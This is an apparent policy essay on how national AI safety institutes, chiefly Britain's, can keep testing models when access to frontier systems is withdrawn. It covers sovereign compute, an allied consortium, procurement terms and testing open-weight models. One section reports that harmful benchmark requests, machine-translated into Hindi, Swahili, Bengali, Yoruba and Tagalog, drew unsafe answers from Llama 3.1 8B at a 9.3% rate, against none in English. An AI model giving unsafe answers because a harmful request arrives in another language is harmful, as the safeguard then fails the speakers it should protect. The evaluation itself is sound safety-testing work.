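Britain's strong national institute did not protect the country from losing access to a model. Anthropic says the UK institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. The European Union negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only after Anthropic had released its successor.

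In a University of Surrey paper, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski consider it almost impossible for Britain to compete directly with American and Chinese developers. They would rather the country run advanced models on its own machines, so that no foreign government could switch them off. They also want officials to include loss of access in national risk registers and procurement terms.

For a testing institute, the most useful part of their advice is a guarantee between governments. It could exempt allied state testers from future export controls, which would be a smaller concession than exempting every foreign customer. Such an exemption would have let allied institutes keep studying the alleged flaw in June. But the US government might not honour it during a scare, so an institute should also plan for losing access.

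A country that runs AI models at home may still depend on foreign companies for computing. Oxford Martin School researchers told MPs in July that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies operate most of the rest and could disable it from abroad. The researchers want the government to control the computing that critical services need. They also propose that Britain develop advanced models with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea in a consortium like CERN (the European physics laboratory) or Airbus (the aircraft maker).

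A consortium would give its members' institutes a model that nobody else could withdraw. The institutes would still need agreements to test the American and Chinese models that their citizens already use. A consortium would also cost far more than an institute.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that for a country with limited resources, a pound spent on the basic security of critical infrastructure currently buys more protection than a pound spent on training an advanced model. The AI-assisted attacks documented so far relied on unpatched software, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski compared basic security with building a model, but a finance minister could fairly ask whether it also buys more protection than testing one. A country whose hospitals still use default passwords should probably change them before it funds model testing.

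### A "second act" for Britain

In September 2026 the UK institute temporarily lost early access to new American models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted by TNW, said that any British AI strategy that relies on the UK institute beyond the next two years "is unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for creators' rights, instead blamed the arrangement itself, saying that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth".

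Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed in November that the institute show it is useful for more than its ties with frontier developers. It would support private testing firms and do research that doesn't require access to unreleased models, partly with ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research. They think the institute could also act as an honest broker on technical questions because neither the United States nor China created it. That seems plausible for a dispute over measurement, but the Chinese government may not see one of the United States' closest allies as neutral.

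Their case for a testing industry relies partly on a government forecast that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year to Britain by 2030. The sector now adds a little over £1 billion a year, so the forecast looks very optimistic. Their point about procurement is stronger, and it applies to much smaller countries too, because any government is a customer. A health ministry buying an AI system for its hospitals can make tests in the national language a condition of the contract, and a supplier that wants the sale has to provide access.

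### Testing open-weight models

Testing an open-weight model needs no permission and can take few resources. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on harmful requests from a public benchmark in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Software translated the requests, and another small model graded the answers. The whole experiment ran on one consumer computer in about two hours.

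The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, but gave 35 to 375 requests (9.3%) across the other five languages. Tagalog had the fewest, with 5 out of 75, and Swahili and Bengali had the most, with 8 each. If language made no difference and five requests got an unsafe answer in only one of two languages, the chance that all five unsafe answers would be in the same language is about 1 in 16. For eight requests, the chance is 1 in 128. The Swahili and Bengali results are therefore fairly convincing, but the Tagalog comparison needs more prompts.

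The automatic grader is the weak point, as it was in the Network's tests, but with only 375 answers, people could do the grading instead. At two minutes an answer, speakers of the five languages would need about 12.5 hours in total to read them all.

Larger models need better equipment. A two-terabyte model fills at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing it to a quarter of its size reduces that to seven, but the compressed model may behave differently. A government can rent this many chips for a few weeks. Hardware isn't always the obstacle. Adan and colleagues describe a Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries. The study ran on a single consumer-grade chip, but no African institution designed the test or analysed the results.

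An institute can't learn everything about the closed models its citizens use by testing open-weight ones, and because open models lag by some months, it would learn about frontier capabilities late. Political pressure could also limit access to open models. The University of Surrey cites reports that Washington has considered restricting Americans' access to Chinese open models. If allies had to follow, Washington would control both their main supply of models and their fallback.

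An institute should download important models as soon as they appear and keep its own copies. It should also keep some of its translated prompts secret for testing the next version.
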